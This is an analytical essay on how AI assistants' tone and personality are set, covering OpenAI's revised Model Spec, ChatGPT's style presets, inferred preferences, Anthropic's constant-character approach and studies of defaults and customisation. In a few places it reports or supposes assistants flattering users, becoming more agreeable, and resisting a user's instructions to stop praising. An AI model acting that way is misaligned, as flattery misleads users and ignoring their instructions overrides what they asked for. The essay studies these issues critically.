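Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives objectivity as an example of the defaults that stayed firm. A model may argue from one viewpoint if a user or developer explicitly asks, but it shouldn't assume they want this just because it expects the answer to please them. OpenAI thus treats perspective more strictly than tone, which the model may adjust without a request.

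OpenAI also admits that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The company says it is exploring new training methods for teaching the values and will share the results later. Cornelißen points out that only using the models can show how well they comply. A model's manner comes largely from post-training, so deleting a paragraph about warmth doesn't by itself make any model less warm. For now, the new edition mainly shows what OpenAI intends.

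OpenAI still sets a default in training and in system prompts, even if the Spec no longer describes it.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", according to developer guidance quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The guidance for GPT-6 Astra had said that the model tended to use lists and tables. Developers can still adjust the tone, but OpenAI suggests that those moving to the new model revisit instructions such as "be concise". Instructions written for a wordy model may affect a terse one differently.

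The deletion makes OpenAI's approach harder for outsiders to criticise. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as "a public reference point" that people could use to understand and criticise the company's approach. When the Spec described a warm and empathetic default, anyone could argue that this was the wrong aim or that ChatGPT wasn't achieving it. It is harder to hold a company to the aim of giving people whatever they prefer. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

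### Asking for a style and having the model guess it

A user states a preference by choosing a preset or writing "keep it short". A model can also infer preferences from complaints, thanks, the user's writing style, or stored memories. The Spec already allowed for inference, since context could override a guideline. The model now relies on it more because it has less written guidance to use when there is little evidence of what the user wants.

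There is a good case for inferring users' preferences. Many people know that an answer annoys them but couldn't say what they would like instead, and a model that detects this annoyance could help them more than a blank text box. People also want different things at different times, and rarely update their settings to match.

Even a stated preference can need interpretation. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and order it if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask. Style requests are similar. Someone who wrote "be brief" in custom instructions last year probably doesn't want a two-sentence answer when she asks what a diagnosis means.

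In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the Spec, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

By that standard, an inferred style is also a prediction. It becomes something like the user's choice if the user can notice and correct it. In another of the Spec's examples, which Infobae reports, a model helps someone compare job offers. It may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the person change it.

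It is hard to do the same for tone. Few people want an answer that begins by explaining that it is short because the user seems impatient. Mowshowitz summarises the Spec as advising the model to work context into an answer silently or naturally where possible, and most people would probably want that for style. But then a user who gets cool, clipped answers can't tell whether the model guessed that she likes them, she once asked for them, or OpenAI changed the default.

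The model also helps create the evidence it uses to infer a user's taste. A user who gets chatty answers may start to write chattily, and the model could then treat this as a sign that she likes chat. A user who doesn't complain may be content, or may have given up complaining. When the model has little information about a person, it may rely mostly on language and culture. Someone who writes in German could then get the style that the model associates with Germans, rather than one based on his own taste. The Spec can't show how often these problems occur.

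OpenAI sets a demanding standard, quoted by Clubic, that users should never have to wonder whether an answer would have been better without personalisation. The company could let people check by offering, on request, a second answer that ignores everything the model has inferred about them. Without such an option, users get a style based on the model's inferences about them. Those inferences may be accurate, and many users may prefer the result to anything they would have chosen from the menu. But OpenAI trained the model that makes the inferences, and OpenAI decides how much evidence is enough to act on.

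The stricter treatment of perspective gives users some protection. In one example from Clubic's article, users who have said they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision, unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view. Warmth is a harder case because the Spec allows a model to infer that a user likes it, and the model could then become more agreeable, which it is meant to avoid. The rule works only if a model can become warmer without also becoming more agreeable.

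### Is loving humanity a matter of style?

Mowshowitz objects to the deletions mainly because some of the deleted text wasn't about style. Earlier editions had user-level sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious". OpenAI has partly cut these and removed references to things like kindness. Mowshowitz writes that "loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire", and he would have liked both sections to move up the hierarchy.

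OpenAI can reasonably reply that care is now one of the five values, and that it includes attention to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. OpenAI also says that the principles behind the five values were already in the Spec, and that it reorganised the document to explain better why a model should act as it does. A value placed at the centre of the document might influence a model more than a separate section that any user could override. One reason not to instruct software to love humanity is that a model could follow the instruction by gushing. Mowshowitz himself finds the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

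He still seems right about the label. How a model expresses concern for people is a matter of taste, and some users will want it to express none, but whether its advice takes their interests into account is not a matter of taste. The distinction matters more now that style depends on inferred preferences. If kindness counts as style, a model might infer from a user's curt messages that he doesn't want kindness, when he only wants shorter sentences. OpenAI probably intends the value of care to prevent this, but that intention would have been clearer if the company had separated manner from character before deleting parts of both.

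### Anthropic's constant character

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, and explicitly separates these from tone and style. Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting, and may take on a different voice or persona when a developer or user has a legitimate reason to ask for one. Anthropic wants Claude to do this like a good actor, who can play many parts while keeping his own values and personality.

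Users have quite a lot of freedom under this scheme. They can ask for crude language or harsh feedback, and developers can give Claude another name and personality in their products. But Claude's principles still apply when it takes on a persona, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

Anthropic has given several reasons for keeping Claude's character constant. In its 2024 post on the subject, it rejected the idea of having the model adopt the views of whoever it was talking to, because that would be pandering. The constitution adds that people may use role-play or sustained pressure to talk a model out of its values. A model with a settled sense of what it cares about should be harder to manipulate in this way.

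Another reason is Anthropic's worry that training a model in a narrow habit can affect its wider conduct. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn that it is the kind of thing that protects itself before it helps people. If habits do spread this way, character and tone are not fully separable in training, and a company has reason to be careful about both the manners it builds in and the presets it offers.

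Observers disagree about whether OpenAI is moving towards this approach. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the October update echoes Anthropic's use of a written constitution. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's document still consists of rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue, and that the contrast has if anything widened. They are describing different changes. OpenAI now uses values to explain more of its guidance, as Anthropic does, but it has also removed some passages that came closest to describing a character.

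Anthropic's design does not let users choose Claude's character. They can have Claude be terse or swear, but Anthropic intends it to remain the same curious, caring Claude. There is no setting for an assistant without a personality, or with one written by somebody else. Amanda Askell is the constitution's main author, so the complaint about a small staff applies especially strongly here.

Anthropic at least says openly that it has kept this decision for itself, and it gives reasons that users can assess. Some are good reasons not to let anyone adjust honesty or concern for the user. They are weaker for traits like curiosity or humour, which a person could reasonably find tiresome in an assistant. Users who do can ask Claude to hide those traits, but if the traits still show, their only other option is another company's assistant.

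## What users can choose in each product and what the company keeps

OpenAI let ChatGPT users write their own style instructions two years before it gave them a list of personalities to pick from. The later controls are easier to use but allow a narrower range of styles.

### How ChatGPT's menu grew

OpenAI released custom instructions on 20 July 2023 as a beta for paying subscribers outside the UK and the EU (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). It extended them to free users on 9 August and to users in the EU and the UK on 21 August.

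In November 2023 OpenAI added custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that run on prewritten instructions, and two months later it opened a public store for them. Users could now write an assistant with the tone they wanted and offer it to other people, which the settings menu has never let them do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it plans to retire custom GPTs and move them to plugins, with timing that varies by plan. Plugins can also carry reusable instructions, so user-written styles may survive the move.

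The first presets arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025, when users could choose Cynic, Robot, Listener or Nerd instead of the default. With GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, OpenAI renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and added Professional, Candid and Quirky, for a total of eight options including the default (Arora, 2025). The new names sound more like qualities a person might want at work. That December, OpenAI advertised the presets to users in India with a pop-up inviting them to try a new personality.

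The same November announcement mentioned an experiment with finer controls over how concise, warm or easy to scan answers were, and how often emojis appeared. The four characteristics released on 19 December were warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, the last of which presumably covered scanning. Enthusiasm had replaced concision, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain why. In June 2026, OpenAI's help page still listed brevity first among the things characteristics adjust, although none of the four adjusts it.

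The choice may have been partly a response to user complaints, which controls for warmth and enthusiasm directly address. Engadget notes that some users were then complaining about the tone of the newly released GPT-5.2, and that others had found GPT-5 unfriendly that summer.

On 17 March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset "to simplify options and improve response quality" and moved everyone who had selected it to the default. The list of presets and characteristics has had no lasting changes since.

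Free-text instructions have also spread to dots, agents OpenAI introduced in September 2026 that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations. Dots got their own custom instructions in November and were available worldwide to Plus subscribers by 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. OpenAI says that dots learn what matters to a user and get things done the user's way, so they rely on inferred preferences as well as written ones. In October, OpenAI began testing a feature with some American subscribers that lets dots send unsolicited text messages. Tone probably matters more in these messages than in answers, because the user hasn't chosen when to receive them. OpenAI also planned to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs in December. Some early testers complained that this change had wiped out the personality they had set up, according to TechRadar's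 *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*.

### What 567 combinations leave out

*These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) listed the controls on 20 October 2026 as the default style, six other styles, and four characteristics with three positions each. OpenAI's help page listed the same controls the month before, so there are still 567 possible combinations (7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

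In December 2025, when the Nerdy preset was still available, users could choose from 648 combinations of presets and characteristic settings. Retiring Nerdy removed 81 of them, leaving 567. Adding a fifth characteristic would triple that total to 1,701, even if it controlled only the colour of the bullet points.

Suppose a user wants short, formal answers in full paragraphs with an occasional dry joke, which is how plenty of newspaper columnists write. She can get mostly full paragraphs by setting headers and lists to "less". For short answers she needs the Efficient preset, which OpenAI says also sorts problems into inputs, levers and outputs where it can. For formality she needs Professional, which comes with business jargon, and for dry jokes she needs Cynical, which comes with teasing. She can select only one of these three presets, so none of the 567 combinations gives her the style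 she wants.

OpenAI has bundled length, formality and humour into the presets, and users can't remove them individually. Every combination is one of seven presets adjusted on four scales, all chosen by OpenAI.

Many qualities of prose have no scale, including sentence length, difficulty of vocabulary, use of metaphor, how soon the answer reaches its conclusion, and how firmly it commits to an opinion. The metaphors in OpenAI's sample answers to "How does photosynthesis work?" include solar panels that make sugar (Default), plants showing off by eating sunlight (Cynical), plants pulling off a neat trick (Friendly) and a "quiet alchemy" (Quirky). A user who likes the Friendly manner but doesn't want metaphors has to write that instruction herself.

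OpenAI says the characteristics work alongside the preset, but it also doesn't explain what happens when the two conflict. Komando recommends Candid with all four characteristics set to "less" for anyone who wants criticism of a draft. But OpenAI describes Candid as encouraging as well as direct, and the preset's sample advice before a presentation ends with "You've got this." Turning down warmth and enthusiasm might remove that encouragement or only reduce it.

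The combinations seem to produce real differences. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reporter who tried them for a weekend found that each change took effect at once, and that ChatGPT could sound like someone from human resources or like an overly dramatic friend. This is one person's impression of the extremes, and it tells us little about the hundreds of combinations in between.

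### What "professional" and "less" mean

Users choose a preset by its name and a one-line description. They can't edit the full prompt behind it or read it in the settings, so OpenAI decides what the name means.

OpenAI describes its Professional preset as formal, with polished, precise phrasing, but the sample answers are more playful than a user might expect. The answer about how to spend a rainy day begins "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". The answer about whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket includes a warning that the user won't get "a furry little Serena Williams". These answers are pleasant enough, but they would surprise a lawyer who chose Professional to avoid this tone. If OpenAI let users edit a preset's text, she could correct it in a minute, and the presets would become starting points instead of a fixed list.

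The positions on the scales also need interpreting. OpenAI defines "less" emoji as sparing use in chatty replies and none in informational ones, so the model has to classify each reply as one or the other. A user who wants no emojis at all has to say so in custom instructions. "Less" formatting means fewer headers and lists and more use of paragraphs.

The middle position isn't fixed either, because it depends on the preset. OpenAI gives nine sample answers for each style. Six of the Quirky answers contain emojis, compared with one of the Default answers and none in the other five styles. Those six Quirky answers are about coding, ants, raccoons and plants. The three conversational ones, where the definition of "less" would still allow a few emojis, have none. So a Quirky user who chose "less" might lose every emoji, while a Default user might hardly notice the change.

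A control that works in any conversation has to be somewhat vague. A setting that banned emojis outright, for example, would be awkward for a person who asked ChatGPT to explain what one meant. But this vagueness means that OpenAI determines how much the model's style changes when a user moves a setting, and the user chooses only the direction.

### The default has moved more often than the menu

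Between January and October 2026, OpenAI removed one preset from the menu and announced at least eight changes to how ChatGPT sounds for people who don't choose a preset. On 22 January it rewrote the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Less than three weeks later it made the same model's tone "more measured and grounded". In March it reduced caveats, and then teasing offers such as "You'll never believe…". GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model in May with fewer gratuitous emojis, and an update later that month reduced long and bullet-heavy answers. After another update in June, OpenAI said responses should feel "more tasteful".

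The eighth change, on 29 October, varied by plan. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that OpenAI made answers shorter and less flattering for users on the Free and Go plans and for people who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their chattier main model and got the new style only from the fallback model used after they reached their message limit. Two people with identical settings could therefore get noticeably different styles of answer.

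Most of these changes sound like improvements, and few people would defend the teasers, but they show that the company makes the larger decisions. Rewriting the default preset's system prompt may not affect someone who uses Candid, but retraining the model is likely to affect every preset. Users who had adjusted their settings to suit the old model then have to notice the change and adjust again. On 20 October, Komando told readers how to stop ChatGPT from opening with a compliment. Nine days later, OpenAI itself reduced the compliments on the free plan, so a free user who had followed the advice may have ended up with a colder assistant than they wanted.

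New features can also add presentation choices that existing settings don't cover. Since 7 October 2026, ChatGPT has been able to mix diagrams, calculators and small interactive tools into the text of its answers, and the model can choose the format itself. This choice affects presentation much more than whether to use a bulleted list, but OpenAI's announcement mentions no setting for it.

### Presets don't govern what ChatGPT drafts

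OpenAI's rule that a preset shouldn't affect what ChatGPT produces on request covers emails, résumés, social media posts and code. ChatGPT is meant to take the style of these from the instructions and the context. In the company's samples for a simple maze game, the remark before the code differs between presets. With Cynical, ChatGPT introduces a game so basic that "it makes Pac-Man look like an epic RPG", while with Efficient it skips the introduction.

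This rule is sensible because people who enjoy sarcasm from an assistant don't want it in a job application. As Komando puts it, an email to a client won't sound like a drill sergeant, but users still have to ask for warmth if they want it.

The presets also leave a large gap, because they mainly affect text that one person reads on a screen and then forgets, while drafts go out under users' names to colleagues, employers and strangers. Suppose a tenant asks for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler and doesn't specify a tone. The model infers one from the context and from what it learned in training about how such emails should sound. Whatever preset she has selected, the tone she left open reflects the company's taste, and the landlord who reads the email had no choice in it. If ChatGPT is making people's writing more alike, the effect would show up in drafts like this, where a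 preset is not much help.

The line between conversation and drafts is not always clear, as when a student pastes an explanation from a chat into an essay. OpenAI says that presets do not apply to drafts, but its help page on characteristics has no matching rule, so it is unclear whether a user who turned warmth down for work questions would also get a colder condolence letter. Custom instructions can cover drafts because users can write anything they like in them, such as a ban on the phrase "I hope this email finds you well."

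### What other assistants offer

Users who switch to another company's assistant get different options, but the split between what they can choose and what the company decides is usually similar. Only ChatGPT's row in the table describes the menu as of October 2026. The other rows describe controls as they were when the companies introduced them, and some may have changed or disappeared since.

| Assistant | Ready-made options | Who writes them | What they vary | Free text | Dates |
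|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Default and six other presets; four characteristics | OpenAI | Manner, formatting, emojis | Custom instructions | Current in October 2026 |
| Claude | Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles | Anthropic; users can add their own | Formality, length, amount of explanation | Preferences; custom styles | Styles from November 2024 |
| Gemini | Gems for jobs such as coaching or editing | Google; users can add their own | Role and task more than tone | Standing instructions; instructions for each Gem | Gems from August 2024 |
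| Copilot | Creative, Balanced and Precise modes; later Real Talk | Microsoft | Inventiveness and length; readiness to challenge the user | Requests in the chat; standing instructions in the Microsoft 365 version | Three modes from March 2023, later dropped; Real Talk from October 2025 |
| Alexa+ | Brief, Chill and Sweet styles | Amazon | Length and warmth of speech | Spoken requests | Early 2026 |
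| Grok | Regular and Fun modes | xAI | Humour | Custom instructions, added later | Fun mode from 2023 to December 2024 |
| Meta AI | Characters, some with celebrities' faces | Meta; users too, from 2024 | The whole persona | Instructions for characters that users create | Celebrity characters from September 2023 to mid-2024 |

The companies offer many of the same styles. Presets for short answers are called Efficient, Concise or Brief, and those for formal answers are called Professional or Formal. Perhaps these are what most people want, or perhaps product teams in the same industry think alike. We can't tell which from the lists. A user who wants solemn answers or long sentences is unlikely to find a preset for them by switching to another company's product.

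Microsoft's old modes were unusual in mixing style with substance. A mode called Precise seems to offer more accurate answers as well as drier ones, and it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly choose less accuracy. OpenAI avoids this problem by saying that its presets change only how ChatGPT communicates.

OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta, four of the seven companies, have each withdrawn at least one ready-made option. Companies across the industry seem able to take back the control over taste they give users, so a user who leaves one assistant over a cancelled style has no particular reason to expect better elsewhere.

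Claude's custom styles differ most from a fixed list. A user can describe a style or upload a sample of writing she likes, and Claude turns it into instructions for a new style, which appears in the same menu as Anthropic's own. The user adds an option of her own this way, but Anthropic's model interprets what she provides, and Claude's underlying character is still the one in the company's constitution.

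### What the blank box asks of the user

Users who dislike the presets can write custom instructions instead. No preset offers the columnist's style, but OpenAI lets users request it in one line: "Be brief and formal, write in paragraphs, and make a dry joke now and then." Experiments would have to show whether the model keeps to that style for long.

Free text is harder to use than a menu because users have to notice what bothers them and put it into words. "No emojis" is easy to write. But a user may find ChatGPT's answers slick without being able to say that too many paragraphs end on a neat contrast, and "don't be slick" gives the model very little to go on. Free text will be most useful to people who write or edit for a living, who probably need less help with their prose than other users do.

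An instruction that a user writes after one irritating answer will apply to everything she asks later, from recipes to medical questions, although the model should make some allowance for the instruction's purpose. Old instructions can also remain in effect. Komando advises readers who pick a blunter preset to delete any leftover request to "be encouraging", and to ask ChatGPT what it remembers about how they like to be spoken to.

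A user who finds it hard to describe the style she wants can paste in a paragraph she admires and ask for more like it. She can also have ChatGPT draft the instruction, but she should check that she agrees with how it describes her taste.

She can also test whether her instructions have any effect by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and a temporary one, then comparing the answers. Temporary chats don't use memory or custom instructions unless the user chooses otherwise. One comparison won't prove much because answers vary anyway, so she would want to try several questions and repeat the test when OpenAI changes the model.

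## Who changes the settings and what users want from them

Only the companies know how many people pick a preset or write custom instructions, and they don't appear to publish the figures. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* gives other usage statistics, including the share of ChatGPT messages sent by different age groups and a ranking of countries by messages per person. For style settings, OpenAI has given a figure for one preset, the retired Nerdy, which produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses. That figure doesn't show how many people used it.

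OpenAI has also described its user research. Simo writes in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings or an open-ended box, while power users want much finer control. OpenAI gives no figures, so the share of users who prefer simple control is unclear.

The nearest thing to an outside figure comes from recruitment for a study of people who customise AI. For *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,071 paid survey-takers in the US and UK, all of whom had used AI of this kind, whether they had personalised "an AI companion in a more permanent way", for instance with custom instructions or by creating their own GPT. Of these, 213 (20 per cent) said yes.

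That figure could be too high or too low. People who take online surveys for money are probably more at ease with software than most ChatGPT users. Those who said yes also went on to a survey that paid £2.25, while the rest got 10p, and 16 of the 213 had misunderstood what customising meant. On the other hand, the words "AI companion" may have led someone who had only told ChatGPT to stop using emojis to answer no, and the question didn't mention presets.

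*ChatGPT's Most Useful Controls Were Never Designed to Be Found*, a newsletter article, claims more confidently that most users have left the custom instructions blank since they signed up. This may well be right, and it would fit the 20 per cent figure, but without usage data it is only an impression.

### What research on defaults suggests

The evidence about defaults in general is much better. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out group, who got an option unless they refused it, with an opt-in group, who got it only if they asked. Where people made a yes-or-no choice, an average of 27 percentage points more of them ended up with the option when it was the default. Across all the results, the opt-out group scored 0.68 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence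 interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The results varied widely around that average. The default clearly had the expected effect in 46 of the 58 cases, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. The researchers estimated that about 98 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They also checked whether weak results had gone unpublished and found that, if anything, some strong ones were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when results differ this much.

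Later work gives more reason for caution. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but this is based on 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) dispute an optimistic reading of the wider research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. So defaults usually matter, but how much they matter varies widely. Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

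They found that defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had. All three conditions could strengthen the effect of ChatGPT's default style. ChatGPT is a consumer product, users may assume that OpenAI thinks the default is best, and after a few months that style is how ChatGPT sounds to them.

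Defaults may have less effect when people take longer to decide. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that many studies had found that making the desired action the default had no effect or a negative one. In their own four experiments, according to the abstract, the default had a bigger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer.

Users may stay with a default tone even after reading it every day for months, because ChatGPT doesn't make them decide how its answers should sound. A person could use the default style for two years without spending ten seconds considering whether to change it.

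### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

OpenAI has published before-and-after figures for a different choice in ChatGPT. Before August 2025, users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, had to select one from a menu. GPT-5 replaced this with a router, software that sends each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*.

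Shortly after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman posted that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025), he gave the increase as a reason for raising the usage limits on these models.

Commentators mostly read the figures as evidence about the old menu. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, said they revealed "quite how few people" had used it to switch from GPT-4o. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) concluded that many people weren't using AI fully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, mentioned users who hadn't known there was a menu and would now get the reasoning model when their questions justified it.

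The figures suggest that a company can change what people get much faster by choosing for them than by offering a menu. But Altman's numbers don't separate questions the router sent to a reasoning model from those users sent there deliberately. They also come from just after a heavily publicised launch, when people were trying things out.

Many free users who never opened the model menu may already have been getting what they wanted. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* covers OpenAI's decision in December 2025 to end automatic switching for Free and Go users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by their feedback,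 Free and Go users preferred the standard chat. But reasoning models also cost OpenAI more to run, so the company had a financial reason to reach that conclusion.

All of this evidence concerns which model answers, not the style of the answer, so 7 per cent and 24 per cent are not estimates of how many people would change their preset. People might be readier to change a style than a model, because few can tell in advance whether a tax question needs a reasoning model, whereas anyone can tell whether they find a joke annoying. They might also be less ready, since an annoying joke does them very little harm.

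### Sixty people and eight sliders

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how people use style controls in a lab-style study, *From Fixed to Flexible*. They recruited 60 people online and gave them a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with eight personality sliders that ran from one to five: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. The slider names came from earlier research on GPT-3. With every message, the software added the current slider positions and their definitions to the prompt.

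Each participant had three conversations in random order. One was about stress before a deadline, and one was about leading a team in which one person wasn't contributing and another had strong, conflicting ideas. The third was about a nightmare in which a giant talking sandwich chases the dreamer through their old school. Participants set all eight sliders beforehand and could then move one after each of six exchanges. The researchers logged the settings and asked about the chatbot's behaviour, the overall experience, and trust.

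The same people wanted the assistant to behave differently in different conversations. The researchers grouped participants whose settings were similar. After talking about the nightmare, 58 per cent were in a group that set decency, engagement, profoundness and serviceability high. After talking about the team problem, 58 per cent were in a group that set only decency and serviceability high, which amounts to a polite and useful assistant without much personality. By the end of the stress conversation, 47 per cent had chosen a lively, supportive partner and 38 per cent had turned down nearly everything except serviceability.

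That split is fairly good evidence that reasonable people differ about tone even when they have the same problem. The differences between tasks are awkward for ChatGPT because one preset applies to every chat. Simo writes that OpenAI's research also suggests most people want directness for some things and empathy for others, but they want one assistant that adapts its tone rather than several personas.

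In the nightmare conversation, 63 per cent of participants moved their sliders up and down in response to what the chatbot did. According to the paper's results section, 63 per cent kept experimenting in the stress conversation, but according to its discussion, most people chose early and made only small changes, so it is unclear which happened.

Seven of the 60 participants asked for presets, such as a "wise old man" or a "business coach", which they could then fine-tune. Others wanted to move several sliders at once, or to see a label such as "Blunt Expert" describing how a combination would sound. Fifteen said that moving the sliders had little effect.

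Seven requests is a small number, and the three ready-made examples everyone saw in the instructions may have prompted them. Still, Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend presets as a starting point, with finer controls for those who want them. ChatGPT's menu works roughly this way, except that users can't edit its presets.

Participants also trusted this chatbot more than they had said they trusted AI in general, with an average score of 3.85 against 3.57. The sliders may not be the reason, because no group used a chatbot with a fixed personality for comparison, and people who have just had three pleasant conversations with a chatbot might trust it more anyway. The study also can't show how many people would look for such controls, because using them was part of the task.

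### Why people customise without being told to

Skjuve and colleagues studied people who had customised an AI before joining the paid study. Between November 2025 and April 2026, participants wrote answers to open-ended questions about what they had changed and why. The researchers excluded 16 people who had misunderstood what customisation meant and 28 who seemed to have used AI to write their answers, and sorted the remaining 169 people's answers into themes. Most of the 169 (63 per cent) had customised an OpenAI product.

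| Motive | Share of participants | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| More useful practical help | 83% | Clear, simple, direct answers with less repeated prompting |
| Emotional support or company | 40% | Warmth, patience, no judgement |
| Trust and reliability | 24% | Sources, consistency, admitting ignorance |
| More pushback | 19% | Honest criticism, holding the user to goals |
| A different degree of human likeness | 14% | More human for some, more like a tool for others |
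| Creativity or playfulness | 14% | Humour, banter, quirks |
| An extension of the self | 10% | The user's own style, values and way of thinking |

Most people gave several motives, and Skjuve and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact percentages. But practical help leads by so much that it is probably the most common motive. For these users, style is often a means to something else. Someone who asks for short answers in simple language may have no view about good prose and just want to finish work sooner.

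ChatGPT's menu has no option for pushback, so the people who asked for it had to write the instruction themselves, and it didn't always work. One user complained that recent models praised everything the user did, and that the AI was "quite resistant to my instructions" to stop. The demand for criticism is surprising, given evidence that people tend to prefer flattering answers. Perhaps people who customise are unusual, or perhaps people ask for criticism but still enjoy praise when they get it.

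Participants also differed on how humanlike they wanted the AI to be. One made it colder to feel "a bit more in control", while others wanted it to sound less like a robot.

About 70 per cent of participants later revised their first attempt, so writing down one's taste seems to take some trial and error. Forty-one per cent involved the AI, for example by asking it to review their instructions, and a few of the others said it hadn't occurred to them that they could. When the AI helped, its own tendencies may have influenced how users described their taste.

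Skjuve and colleagues interpret these findings through what they call AI individualism, the idea that people increasingly tailor AI to their own needs and treat it as a personal source of support. They also see a danger of "pseudo-autonomy", because many participants felt that customising gave them control and ownership while the provider still determined much of how the AI behaved. At least one participant had noticed this, writing that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system".

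The researchers also suspect that customising an AI makes people trust it more than they should. Some participants believed their version had become more accurate, but the researchers didn't test whether it had.

Some users go much further than changing a setting. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions, adding features such as external memory and scheduled messages. For nine of the women, the companion was a romantic partner. Six had never programmed before. The participants were enthusiasts recruited on social media, so the study can't show how common it is for users to do this much work to get the companion they want.

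### Being given a style you would have chosen

People who have customised an assistant generally say they like the result. They may like it because it suits them better, or because they chose it themselves. To find out, researchers could let one group choose a preset, then assign each member of a second group the preset that a matched person in the first had picked. Any difference in how much the two groups liked their presets would come from the choosing.

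Skjuve and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment by Song and others in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed.

If that holds for ChatGPT, OpenAI gains from offering style controls even when they don't improve the answers, because users who have adjusted something will complain less. High satisfaction among people who use presets would then be weak evidence that the presets are any good. A comparison of unlabelled answers, like the one employees made between pension portfolios, would be better evidence. But some of the extra satisfaction may be legitimate, because people can reasonably prefer something they chose themselves to something better that somebody else chose.

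### Three reasons to leave a setting alone

If OpenAI announced that 90 per cent of its users had never touched a style setting, the figure alone would not show why. Some might be content with the default, some might not know about the alternatives, and some might know about the settings and want something different but never get round to changing them.

OpenAI could learn a lot about why users keep the Default style by giving new users different starting styles at random. In a hypothetical result, 95 per cent of those who start with Default keep it, and 93 per cent of those who start with Efficient keep that. Because the groups are random, they should contain the same mix of tastes. At most 12 per cent of users (5 plus 7) would then leave either style, and at least 88 per cent would keep whichever they were given, so the 95 per cent would not show that users prefer Default. If most of the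 Efficient group switched to Default instead, contentment with Default would be a much better explanation for why users keep it.

The 88 per cent could still be happy with either style, unaware of the settings, or unwilling to bother. To estimate how many were unaware, OpenAI could tell a random half of users about the settings and see how many more of them made a change. It may already have such evidence from its pop-up in India, if it kept a comparison group. To estimate how many couldn't be bothered, it could show users unlabelled answers in several styles and count those who clearly preferred another style and knew about the settings but hadn't switched.

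The best result for the company is that users are content with the default. People who know the alternatives and still prefer it have good reason to accept it, and it would be strange to call it an imposition. But they have accepted a particular style, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default manner repeatedly in 2026, so people who liked the January version haven't necessarily agreed to the October one.

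The argument that presets make company taste legitimate is much weaker if users don't know the presets exist, because an option that someone has never heard of gives them no control. OpenAI could easily fix this by showing every new user the same answer in three or four styles before the first chat, with a button to skip. If it knew that most people were unaware of the settings and still didn't tell them, it could hardly cite the settings in its defence.

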